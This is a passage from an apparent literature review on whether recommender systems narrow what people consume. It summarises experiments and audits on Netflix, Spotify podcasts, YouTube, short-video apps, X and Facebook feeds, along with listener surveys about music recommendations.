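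Podcast labels add further uncertainty. The researchers divided each stream equally among the podcast's category tags, so one stream of a podcast tagged as comedy, educational, family and stories gives a listener an entropy of 1.386, while one stream of a podcast with a single tag gives zero. Listeners averaged fewer than two streams each, so their scores depended heavily on how creators had tagged the shows. Holtz and colleagues say they cannot determine how much of the fall came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

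### Personalisation and popularity lists for serialised content

*When Personalization Expands Markets* (Sohn, Kim and Lee, 2026) also compared personalised recommendations with popularity-based ones. The experiment covered 400,000 users and 714 titles over 91 days on a platform that publishes digital content in episodes. Personalisation increased total engagement, paid consumption and the number of new titles people took up, and made consumption less concentrated.

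The researchers argue that this could not happen if titles were competing for a fixed amount of consumption. An episode takes little commitment, people can follow several series at once, and they have free time between releases. Hits can therefore lose share without losing plays. If hits get 80 of 100 plays before personalisation and 84 of 120 afterwards, their share falls from 80% to 70% even though they get more plays. The extra consumption may still have replaced time spent on other apps.

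### Netflix's frozen and improving recommenders

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* analyses an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. Netflix froze its recommender for one group and kept making its usual improvements for the other. These included redesigning the model, changing the weight given to plays and ratings in training, and updating the data the model used. None of the changes was meant to promote less popular titles.

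The researchers defined superstars as the most-played 5% of titles, the long tail as the least-played 50%, and the middle tail as the rest. The improved system shifted recommendations and plays from superstars to the middle tail, with little change in the long tail. The HHI across titles fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Plays probably changed less because people also search for titles and continue series they already started.

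Subscribers with the improved system played 1.2% more distinct titles, made 0.62% more plays, watched for 0.37% more hours and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the share of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share of titles rated positively when Netflix asked for a rating. The ratio of positive to negative ratings did not change. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles they were less sure to enjoy. After allowing for this, they could not tell whether individual choices had become better or worse.

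These effects are small because they reflect only two months of progress on a mature system. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment does not show how these compare with unpersonalised ones. The count of distinct titles also does not measure variety of genre, since someone who tries one more crime drama raises the count without broadening her tastes. All the authors worked at Netflix, which has an interest in showing that its recommender benefits titles beyond the biggest hits.

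### Popularity as the default when data are thin

The Netflix researchers explain the shift with a model in which a recommender falls back on popularity when it knows too little about a person's taste. The value of a title to a viewer is its general popularity, μ, plus an amount that depends on how well it suits that viewer. The system knows μ but gets only a noisy signal about the second part. It therefore scores each title as:

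score = μ + *w* × signal

*w* = ασ² / (1 + ασ²)

Here σ² measures how much tastes vary, and α is the precision of the signal, which rises with the quality of the algorithm and the amount of data about the title. When there is little data, *w* is close to zero and the score depends almost entirely on popularity.

Suppose σ² is 1 and three titles have popularities of 2 (the superstar), 1 (the middle-tail title) and 0 (the long-tail title). The superstar's signal is neutral. The other two signals are both 3, which suggests that those titles suit the viewer well. The precision is 0.25 for the middle-tail signal and 0.05 for the long-tail signal. A better algorithm then makes both signals four times as precise.

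| | Popularity | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle-tail title | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Long-tail title | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The improvement moves the middle-tail title ahead of the superstar. The long-tail title remains far behind, because the system still has too little evidence that the viewer would like it.

In the simplest version of the model, the system recommends one title to each viewer, and it chooses the superstar whenever it fails to identify a better match. The superstar's share of recommendations is therefore:

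*pS* + *pM*(1 − *qM*) + *pL*(1 − *qL*)

Here *p* is the share of viewers for whom a title is the best match, and *q* is the probability that the system recognises this. S, M and L stand for superstar, middle tail and long tail. Suppose the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, and the system recognises 60% of the middle-tail matches and 10% of the long-tail ones. The superstar then gets 50 + 16 + 9 = 75% of recommendations, although it is the best match for only half of viewers. If the system instead recognises 70% of the middle-tail matches, the superstar's share falls to 71%.

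In the model, the researchers assume rather than prove that the middle tail gains most for a system as advanced as Netflix's, but they show how this could happen. When a recommender is poor, improvements mainly help it match people with superstars. Later improvements help the middle tail and, once the middle tail is well matched, eventually the long tail.

They expect the same forces to operate in music. But Netflix had only about 7,000 titles in the United States, whereas Villermet and colleagues' study of Deezer had more than 160,000 artists in its bottom tier alone. A music service may therefore have far more items with too little data for better algorithms to help.

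### Simulating other recommenders on Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data on about two million US users over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal depends on the viewer's history and increases if Netflix recommends it. They then simulated viewing with three other kinds of recommendations.

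| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in Gini coefficient | Change in HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

Measured by the HHI, viewing under Netflix's current system was much less concentrated than under the popularity list and only slightly more concentrated than under random recommendations. The Gini coefficient was nearly the same for all three. The HHI is especially sensitive to a few very large shares, while the Gini coefficient reflects inequality across the whole catalogue.

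For example, suppose one of ten titles gets 40% of plays and the other nine share the rest equally. The Gini coefficient is 0.30 and the HHI is 0.20. If five titles get 16% each and five get 4% each, the Gini coefficient is still 0.30, but the HHI is 0.136. Researchers who reported only the Gini coefficient would find no difference in concentration between the two cases.

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people are more likely to play a title Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to play it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to selection, since Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to play them. They attribute another 6.8% to the boost a recommendation would give an average user, and 41.9% to the extra boost among the people Netflix chose, which was largest for moderately popular titles. Because of selection, a service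 that counted every play of a recommended title as an effect of the recommendation would greatly exaggerate the influence of its recommendations.

To check the model, the researchers ran a randomised experiment that made some categories of titles more prominent. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. However, the simulated replacements are much larger changes than those in the experiment, and people would probably trust recommendations less if they became random. The matrix-factorisation system was also a basic, untuned version. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

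### A shopping site with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment on 1,138,238 visitors to a large retailer's Canadian website over two weeks in August 2013. The comparison group saw no recommendations. The other two groups saw a panel of similar products on product pages, selected by collaborative filtering. One group's panel was based on what other customers had viewed, and the other group's on what other customers had bought.

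Purchases per visitor were about 5% higher with either panel. Purchases across the site also became more concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient across product subcategories, and this effect was larger for the panel based on purchases. Niche products sold more than without recommendations, but popular products gained more, so the niche products' share of sales fell. A recommender could therefore increase a small producer's sales while reducing its market share.

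The variety of each person's purchases stayed about the same or rose slightly. Lee and Hosanagar examined which products people bought together and found that recommendations helped individuals explore new products but led similar people to the same ones. Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted this pattern.

The evidence on individuals is weaker than the evidence on the whole site, because the measure used could barely register broadening or narrowing. The researchers calculated each person's Gini coefficient across everything the retailer sold, so anyone who bought one item scored close to 1. Most buyers bought only one item during the experiment, and the average was about 0.998 in every group.

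### Algorithms and editors on a news site

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) report an experiment comparing automated personalisation with human curation of online news. An earlier account of the research, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, reports that personalisation could get more engagement than an editor, but that editors did better when the system had little data on the reader or when news was breaking. More data helped the algorithm, but the gains soon diminished.

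Personalisation also reduced the diversity of what people read. According to Holtz and colleagues, this effect spread to sections of the site that were not personalised, much as the podcast recommendations affected listening outside the Home screen. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) found in a draft of *The Editor and the Algorithm* that readers whose habits were closer to the average engaged more. Similarly, in the tests on music data, people with unusual tastes often got less accurate recommendations.

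Comparing an algorithm with an editor is different from comparing it with a popularity list, because editors can deliberately put politics, sport and culture on the same page. Replacing them with an algorithm may remove that variety. The same could apply to a music service that replaces staff-made playlists, although on Deezer those playlists leaned towards famous artists.

### Information and mere exposure

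A recommendation can influence people by making them notice an item or by giving them reason to think they would like it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects in an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. The registered plan, *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, 2021), scheduled the experiment for March to October 2021.

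For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 films the site would have been most likely to recommend and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. It never recommended those in the second, but the researchers surveyed users about how good they expected some of them to be, which brought those films to their attention. The third group got neither treatment. Because the researchers randomised films instead of people, they could compare films that suited the same person about equally well.

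Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films in the untreated group. Exposure alone raised this to 1.4%, and recommendation raised it to 3.0%. Recommendations also made people much more likely to open a film's details page, while exposure alone did not. Recommendations made users who had been unsure about a film more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. The latest version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), adds that information mattered most for less experienced users.

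These findings favour simulations that treat recommendations as information over those in which people choose items mainly because they are high on the list. However, the survey was an imperfect substitute for exposure, because a film could appear repeatedly in a user's recommendations but only occasionally in surveys. Some of the apparent effect of information may therefore come from seeing the film more often.

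Aridor and colleagues also criticise experiments that compare personalised recommendations with popularity lists. The lists contain different items, and the personalised ones usually suit the user better, so researchers cannot tell whether people consumed more because of the information in the recommendations or because they saw more suitable items. This criticism applies to the Spotify podcast experiment, which still shows that one list produced more streaming than the other but provides limited evidence about why.

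### Which results conflict

The table shows what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | Baseline | Measure and result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues (podcasts) | Favourites of the user's demographic group | Category entropy of listeners' streams fell 11.51%; Gini coefficient across podcasts fell 7.2% | 2 weeks |
| Sohn and colleagues (serialised content) | Popularity-based recommendations | Market concentration fell | 91 days |
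| *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Netflix) | An older version of the same recommender | Distinct titles per user rose 1.2%; HHI of plays fell 1.2% | 60 days |
| Lee and Hosanagar (shopping) | No recommendations | Individual Gini coefficient stayed flat or fell slightly; Gini coefficient across the site rose | 2 weeks |
| *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (news) | Human editors | Diversity of reading fell | – |
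| Aridor and colleagues (films) | Equally suitable films without a recommendation | Share of films watched rose from 1.2% to 3.0% | 6 months |

The clearest apparent conflict is between the podcast study, where personalisation spread consumption more widely, and the shopping study, where it concentrated purchases. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity could explain it. The measure probably does not fully explain the conflict, because both studies calculated Gini coefficients for overall consumption and got opposite results.

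A simpler explanation is the choice of baseline. Suppose the biggest hits get 20% of plays when a service recommends nothing, 30% when it personalises and 50% when it shows everyone a popularity chart. The same personalised recommender then concentrates listening compared with no recommendations but spreads it out compared with the chart.

The results for individuals also conflict less than they seem to. Netflix subscribers played more distinct titles, while Spotify listeners streamed a narrower mix of categories, and both can happen when someone explores a favourite genre in more depth. The shopping study found no narrowing, but its measure could barely have detected any. The podcast and news studies both found narrowing compared with a list that did not depend on the user's past choices.

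How widely personalisation spreads consumption appears to depend on the quality of the algorithm as well as the choice of baseline. In simulations by Zielnicki and colleagues, replacing a popularity list with matrix factorisation would reduce one measure of concentration, the HHI, by only about 3.5% and raise another, the Gini coefficient, by about 1.2%. Personalisation therefore does not always spread consumption much more widely than a popularity list does. Spotify's neural network, however, reduced the Gini coefficient by 7.2% compared with demographic favourites, and Netflix's current system produced far less concentration than matrix factorisation.

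None of these experiments directly tests whether music services create filter bubbles. Lee and Hosanagar's experiment included a group without recommendations, but it studied shopping and measured only what people viewed and bought. The Netflix experiment measured recommendations directly, but both of its groups had personalisation. An experiment that randomly assigned music listeners to no recommendations, a popularity list or personalised recommendations could measure all the relevant differences on one service.

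An experiment would also need to run long enough for feedback to build up. Spotify's podcast lists stayed fixed throughout its experiment. The shopping site's algorithm retrained every three days, but about 77% of the visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations, so most of the new data came from people whose behaviour the system had not influenced. To measure the full feedback loop, a service would have to train a separate recommender for each group on that group's data alone, and keep the groups apart for months.

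## Audits and experiments on video and social media feeds

Only a platform can run an experiment that gives different groups of users different recommenders for months. Outside researchers have used other methods, mostly to study YouTube, short-video apps and social networks, and often with political content. Many of these studies record what the system shows people, which play logs from music services do not include. Some also measure whether people's opinions change.

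### Four ways to study a feed

The cheapest method uses automated accounts, which researchers call sock puppets. A program opens an account, watches videos or follows other accounts according to a fixed rule, and records every recommendation. Researchers can create many accounts that differ in only one respect. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* did this on Twitter, varying the sources that the accounts first followed. Accounts that started with right-leaning sources kept seeing conservative posts, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre. The method's weakness is that real people don't follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the first suggestion.

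Paired accounts make the comparison more realistic. Both accounts first watch the same videos, so the platform has the same information about each. One then keeps watching what a real person watched, while the other follows the recommendations. Any later difference between the accounts reflects how that person's choices differed from the algorithm's recommendations.

In a third design, volunteers donate their own data, for example by installing a browser extension that records their feed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that for 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified their far-left friends' posts by about 22%, with a plausible range of 5% to 43% because the sample was so small. Donated data capture real behaviour, but volunteers may differ from other users, and their data don't show what they would have seen under another system.

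Researchers can also run randomised experiments on real feeds, either by paying people to switch settings or by using a browser extension to reorder posts as they load. These experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect, but they usually last only days or weeks.

### Where YouTube's suggestions lead

In *Tubes and bubbles topological confinement of YouTube recommendations*, Roth, Mazières and colleagues (2020) mapped the videos that YouTube suggests alongside a given video when it has no information about the viewer. They started from 684 popular or political videos. For each one, they collected the suggestions that appeared consistently, then the suggestions for those videos, and so on for three steps.

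The networks contained about 3,200 videos on average, compared with the 8,420 that three steps would reach if every video led to 20 others and no suggestion repeated. Many paths therefore led back to the same videos. Networks around the most-viewed videos tended to be the smallest. A simulated viewer who clicked at random in these small networks came across more distinct videos but fewer categories. In Shakespeare and colleagues' study of Deezer, algorithms similarly introduced people to more new artists but from a narrower musical range.

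Roth and colleagues suggest that YouTube has more data on popular videos and can therefore link them more tightly to similar ones. YouTube also tended to suggest videos with about as many views as the starting video, especially when that video was very popular. It did not push viewers of obscure videos towards hits.

After about two weeks, an average of 58% of a video's consistent suggestions were new to that video, but almost four in five of the later suggestions had already appeared somewhere in the original network.

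None of these suggestions depended on who was watching, so they are not evidence that personalisation caused a filter bubble. They do show that a system can keep people within a topic without knowing anything about them.

### Separating viewers' choices from the algorithm's

Audits of political videos on YouTube have reached conflicting conclusions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another that found the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) bases its conclusion on tests of accounts with six political personas. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites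 a study by Brown and colleagues in which real users followed fixed clicking rules and all received recommendations that leaned centre-right.

Even a flawless audit of this kind would not show whether the algorithm makes people's viewing more partisan, because it doesn't record what the same people would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used paired accounts to address this. They chose 125 real viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels.

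For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's real history. The other three followed rules: one always picked the top sidebar suggestion, one a random sidebar suggestion, and one a random homepage video.

Suppose the account that copies the person averages 0.20 on a scale where 0 is non-partisan, and the account that follows the top suggestion averages 0.12. An ordinary audit would record only the 0.12 and might conclude that YouTube pushes people towards partisan videos. Comparing the two accounts shows that this person's own choices were more partisan than the top suggestions.

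Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the four accounts differed little for centrist viewers. For far-right viewers, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person, and the gap grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. A test with far-left viewers gave similar results. They found no consistent effect on the popularity of the videos.

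They conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence. But the recommendations were only more moderate than heavy partisans' own viewing, and could still have been unbalanced. Almost any system that mixes in some general-interest videos would recommend a more moderate selection than someone with extreme tastes would choose, just as most music recommenders would broaden the listening of someone who plays only black metal. The real histories, from 2021 and 2022, may also reflect earlier recommendations, as organic listening on music services can.

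In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

The accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to a slower change. The findings also apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of what it called borderline content and harmful misinformation.

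### Steering what people are recommended

Automated accounts can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions, so Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people in the United States for four experiments. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four real YouTube suggestions. They could watch up to five videos, and a typical session lasted 23 minutes.

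The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two systems. The balanced system always offered two videos from each side of the issue. The slanted system offered three videos that agreed with the one just watched and one that disagreed. People with liberal or conservative views on the issue always started with a video from their own side.

On average, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often under the slanted system than under the balanced one, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The slanted system also changed how long some groups watched. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted suggestions. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner.

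Attitudes barely moved on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), on which the researchers could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two significant effects of the slanted system, both in the third experiment. It shifted conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who started with a conservative video by 0.05.

One reason may be that the slanted system changed people's viewing less than you would expect from its three-to-one ratio, because the slant followed the last video watched, not the first. For someone choosing at random, the chance of picking a video on the same side as the first is 75% for the second video, 62.5% for the third, 56% for the fourth and 53% for the fifth. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system, which adds about half a video over four choices. The actual changes of 6 and 12 percentage points equal about a quarter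 and a half of a video per person.

The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, giving 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to attitudes. Moderates' attitudes did differ modestly depending on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect persuasion.

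These experiments did not test personalisation based on a long viewing history, because the suggestions depended only on the current video. They also covered just two issues, on which many people may already have had firm views.

### Short-video apps

Short-video apps learn quickly because each swipe indicates whether the viewer wanted to keep watching. They also give viewers less choice than YouTube does, since the next video usually plays without the viewer selecting it from a list. Several researchers have studied TikTok using automated accounts. In 2022, Boeker and Urman used them to investigate which factors affect its personalisation. More recent research uses AI models to make such accounts behave more like particular people.

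Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, recorded 1,719 video views by two volunteers, used an automated system to interview each volunteer, and trained a model to imitate how long they watched. They then ran the two simulated viewers on new accounts on the Chinese video platform Bilibili. Over the course of 800 videos, the number of categories per 50 videos fell by 20% for one viewer and 40% for the other.

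The results show that the feeds narrowed, but not how much of the narrowing went beyond what the viewers' tastes would explain. A new account may get a broad mix at first because the system is still learning what the person likes. The study also had no comparison account that watched at random, so changes in what Bilibili was showing everyone could have caused some of the narrowing.

To test whether a viewer could escape a narrow feed, Zhao and colleagues reversed the simulated viewers' behaviour after 400 videos. Each viewer now watched briefly the kinds of videos it had previously watched for a long time, and vice versa. On three Chinese platforms, including Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, the researchers scored how much the mix of categories changed after the reversal, from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no categories in common).

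| | Bilibili | Douyin | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Viewer B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25% of viewer A's feed, while music videos became much more common. Douyin hardly responded to viewer B. However, two samples of 400 videos would differ somewhat by chance even if nobody changed their behaviour, and the researchers did not measure by how much.

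The model also imitated the viewers only roughly. Its watch-time predictions were off by an average of 5 seconds for viewer A, who typically watched for 5 seconds, and by 19 seconds for viewer B, who typically watched for 7. With only two viewers, there is at most weak evidence that the platforms differ.

*An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2022) followed 569,975 people for up to a year after they joined the video app Kuaishou on 1 January 2021. The research team, which included Kuaishou employees, recorded both the videos the app showed and those that people watched at least halfway through.

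Both the videos the app showed people and the videos they watched became more varied for about two months. After that, the number of categories fell, while entropy fell for most users and stayed level for the most active ones. People watched a less varied mix than the app showed them, and the researchers attribute this gap to people's own choices. Part of the gap in the number of categories is automatic, however, because people can't watch a category that the app never shows them.

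Li and colleagues then asked whether people who got more accurate recommendations watched a narrower range of videos. They measured accuracy as the share of shown videos that a person watched. The correlation between accuracy and the variety of videos a person watched was only −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. When they followed each person from day to day, the correlations also clustered around zero. They conclude that better personalisation does not necessarily narrow what people watch.

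That conclusion depends on how they measured variety. They divided each person's entropy by the maximum possible for the number of categories that person had watched, to allow for differences in how much people watched. Someone who splits their viewing equally among 4 categories therefore scores 1, the same as someone who splits it equally among 20. This score measures how evenly people spread their viewing, but the clearest decline over the year was in the number of categories. More accurate recommendations could reduce that number without changing the score.

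People's interests predicted the variety of videos they watched somewhat better. Those who followed a wider range of creators tended to watch a wider range of videos, with a correlation of 0.17. But when Li and colleagues counted only creators whom people had followed without the recommender's help, for example after a search, the correlation was almost zero. They take this as a sign that the recommender missed some of people's interests. Alternatively, the recommender may have influenced both whom people followed and what they watched, which would explain why the correlation appears only when follows made through its recommendations are included.

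*Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, a review by Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026), also argues that personalisation need not narrow a feed. Users' searches, changes in their interests and deliberate exploration by the system can all interrupt the process. The researchers propose testing whether adding extra variety to people's feeds from outside this process weakens it.

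### Ranked and chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter

An obvious baseline for a ranked social network feed is a chronological list of posts from the accounts a person follows. This list shows what people would see without ranking, though it is not neutral, because they choose whom to follow.

Roth and colleagues list a 2015 study of news exposure on Facebook, by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, among those suggesting that algorithms did not show people less diverse content than they would otherwise have seen. Later research, summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that a significant share of what people saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources, partly but not mainly because of personalisation.

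During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether changing Facebook and Instagram feeds would change people's politics. In one experiment, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) write in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The academics measured polarisation between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

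Another experiment showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources and also found no effect on polarisation. Participants in both experiments were already using a ranked feed, so the experiments tested the effect of taking it away after years of use.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* surveyed Twitter users on how individual posts made them feel about their own political side and the other side. Posts chosen by the ranking algorithm made people feel worse about the other side than posts from the chronological feed did. A reaction to a single post may fade within minutes, so this result is compatible with the lack of lasting effects on Facebook and Instagram.

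### Changing the feed on X

Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects on attitudes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension used a language model to identify these posts in each participant's feed, then reordered the feed before the participant saw it. The study later appeared in *Science*, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

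The experiment ran in the summer of 2024. Each person took part for ten days, and the extension left their feed unchanged for the first three. In one part of the study, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91%. In the other part, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which raised that group's exposure by 23%.

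Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. The estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees for the cooling.

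Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they used the feed, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This experiment changed the tone of people's feeds rather than the variety of viewpoints in them. A feed can contain many viewpoints and still be full of hostility, so the results provide little evidence about filter bubbles. But they show that ranking can affect how people feel about political opponents within a week.

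Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On a combined measure of opinions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

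Among the 3,759 people who had previously used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. This group was about three times as large, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People continued to follow these activists after switching the algorithm off, so it still influenced what they saw in the chronological feed. This could also explain why the experiment with a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram found no effect, and it is relevant to laws that require platforms to offer a feed without profiling.

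The two groups may also have differed in other ways. About a quarter of people on X had chosen the chronological feed over the default algorithmic one, and they may have been easier to influence or may have followed different accounts. The random assignment supports each result but does not fully explain the difference between the two results.

The table compares the experiments that report figures for each part.

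| Experiment | People | Duration | Change in exposure | Change in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: slanted suggestions | 6,044 analysed | One session | Suggestions agreeing with the last video rose from 50% to 75% | None in most groups; 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 in two |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | Hostile posts fell 91% | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
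| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | Hostile posts rose 23% | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | More conservative posts, fewer from traditional media | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | The reverse | None detected |

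### Why a changed feed may not change opinions

A narrower feed changes someone's opinion only if the person notices the difference, consumes different content as a result and finds it persuasive. The effect can shrink at each step. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a large change in the suggestions led people to watch, on average, less than one extra like-minded video, and those videos may have repeated arguments that people already knew.

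It is also uncertain whether a less diverse feed increases or reduces polarisation. Someone who sees fewer opposing views may become more extreme because nobody challenges them, or less hostile because nothing provokes them. Piccardi and colleagues cite field experiments in which more exposure to the other side reduced polarisation and others in which it increased it. Researchers therefore can't infer a change in opinion from a feed's diversity, even if they measure it perfectly.

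Sadiq and Shukla (2026) reviewed 60 studies from 2020 to 2025 in *Consensus or conflict?*. They found more extensive and direct evidence that recommenders change what people see than that recommenders polarise people. Only some of the studies directly examined how people's reactions to one set of recommendations affect the next set.

Short experiments may miss effects that build up slowly. Suppose one session shifts attitudes by 0.002 on Liu and colleagues' scale, far less than they could detect. If the shifts from 50 sessions add up, the total is 0.1, larger than any effect they found for the slanted system. But if each shift fades before the next session, the total stays close to zero. A single-session experiment can't show which of these happens.

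The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the seven-week study of X works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than party identity. Another researcher on the study told PsyPost that the effects on opinions were small by the usual standards, but that people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

Experiments on a small share of users also leave the supply of content unchanged. If a platform rewards angry posts for everyone, people may write more of them, and these posts reach both the treatment and comparison groups. Comparing the groups would not reveal this effect, however long the experiment lasted.

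### How far these findings apply to music

Political audits usually place each video or post on a left-right scale. A feed that moves towards the centre is more moderate but not necessarily more varied, since it could consist entirely of similar reports from mainstream news channels. Music has no such scale. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' finding that YouTube moderated partisan viewing therefore doesn't imply that it would broaden anyone's taste in music.

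Studies that classify videos by topic instead of politics are more relevant here, but their categories are often too broad. Roth and colleagues found that videos in YouTube's "Music" category mostly led to other music videos, but this doesn't show whether the suggestions stayed within one genre.

The weak effects on political attitudes are also less reassuring for music. In politics, many people worry about narrow exposure mainly because it might change opinions or harm democracy. But a listener who never hears music she would have loved loses something even if her tastes stay the same. Musical tastes, which change with exposure in Knight's model, may also shift more easily than views on gun control.

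The methods used in these audits may be more useful for music research than the findings are. Researchers could give two accounts on a music service the same listening history, taken from a real person, then have one account keep playing that person's own choices while the other plays whatever the service picks next. Comparing the range of genres and artists each account plays would show whether the service narrows or broadens that person's listening. A third account that plays a fixed selection from many genres would show how quickly the recommendations change when someone's tastes appear to widen.

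## What listeners and artists report

Play logs and automated accounts show what a service offers and what people do with it, but researchers have to ask listeners whether they have noticed their recommendations becoming repetitive, whether they mind, and whether they want anything different. The answers matter most for over-personalisation, because the same run of similar songs may bore one person and suit another.

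### Boredom and the effort of trying something new

Focus group participants in *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience* (2022) associated sameness with boredom. One said that if everything sounds similar, "I may get tired after a bit". But they also saw unfamiliar music as a risk. Another participant called trying something new "really hard" and doubted that a recommender could make it more attractive. People can therefore dislike repetition and still avoid unfamiliar music, so continued listening to familiar songs does not prove they are satisfied.

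*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) examined whether recommendations change people's beliefs about a genre. One group received more diverse recommendations of electronic music than the other. In a survey at the end, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the genre and how much they would have agreed before the study. Average agreement that electronic music is mostly fast and energetic fell from 4.26 to 3.51 in the high-diversity group and from 4.15 to 3.69 in the low-diversity group.

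Most of the shift occurred in both groups, so hearing more electronic music may have mattered more than how varied it was. The "before" ratings also relied on memory, and someone who has just discovered slow, quiet electronic music may exaggerate how narrow her earlier view was.

### Wanting novelty and choosing the familiar

Shakespeare and Roth combined a survey of Deezer users with records of their behaviour to compare how much novelty people wanted from the algorithm, how much it showed them, and how much they chose to play. Users commonly said they wanted a balance of new and familiar music, but they played less new music than the algorithm offered. The researchers relate this to the idea of a "self-imposed" filter bubble, in which people narrow their listening mostly through their own choices. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on Kuaishou.

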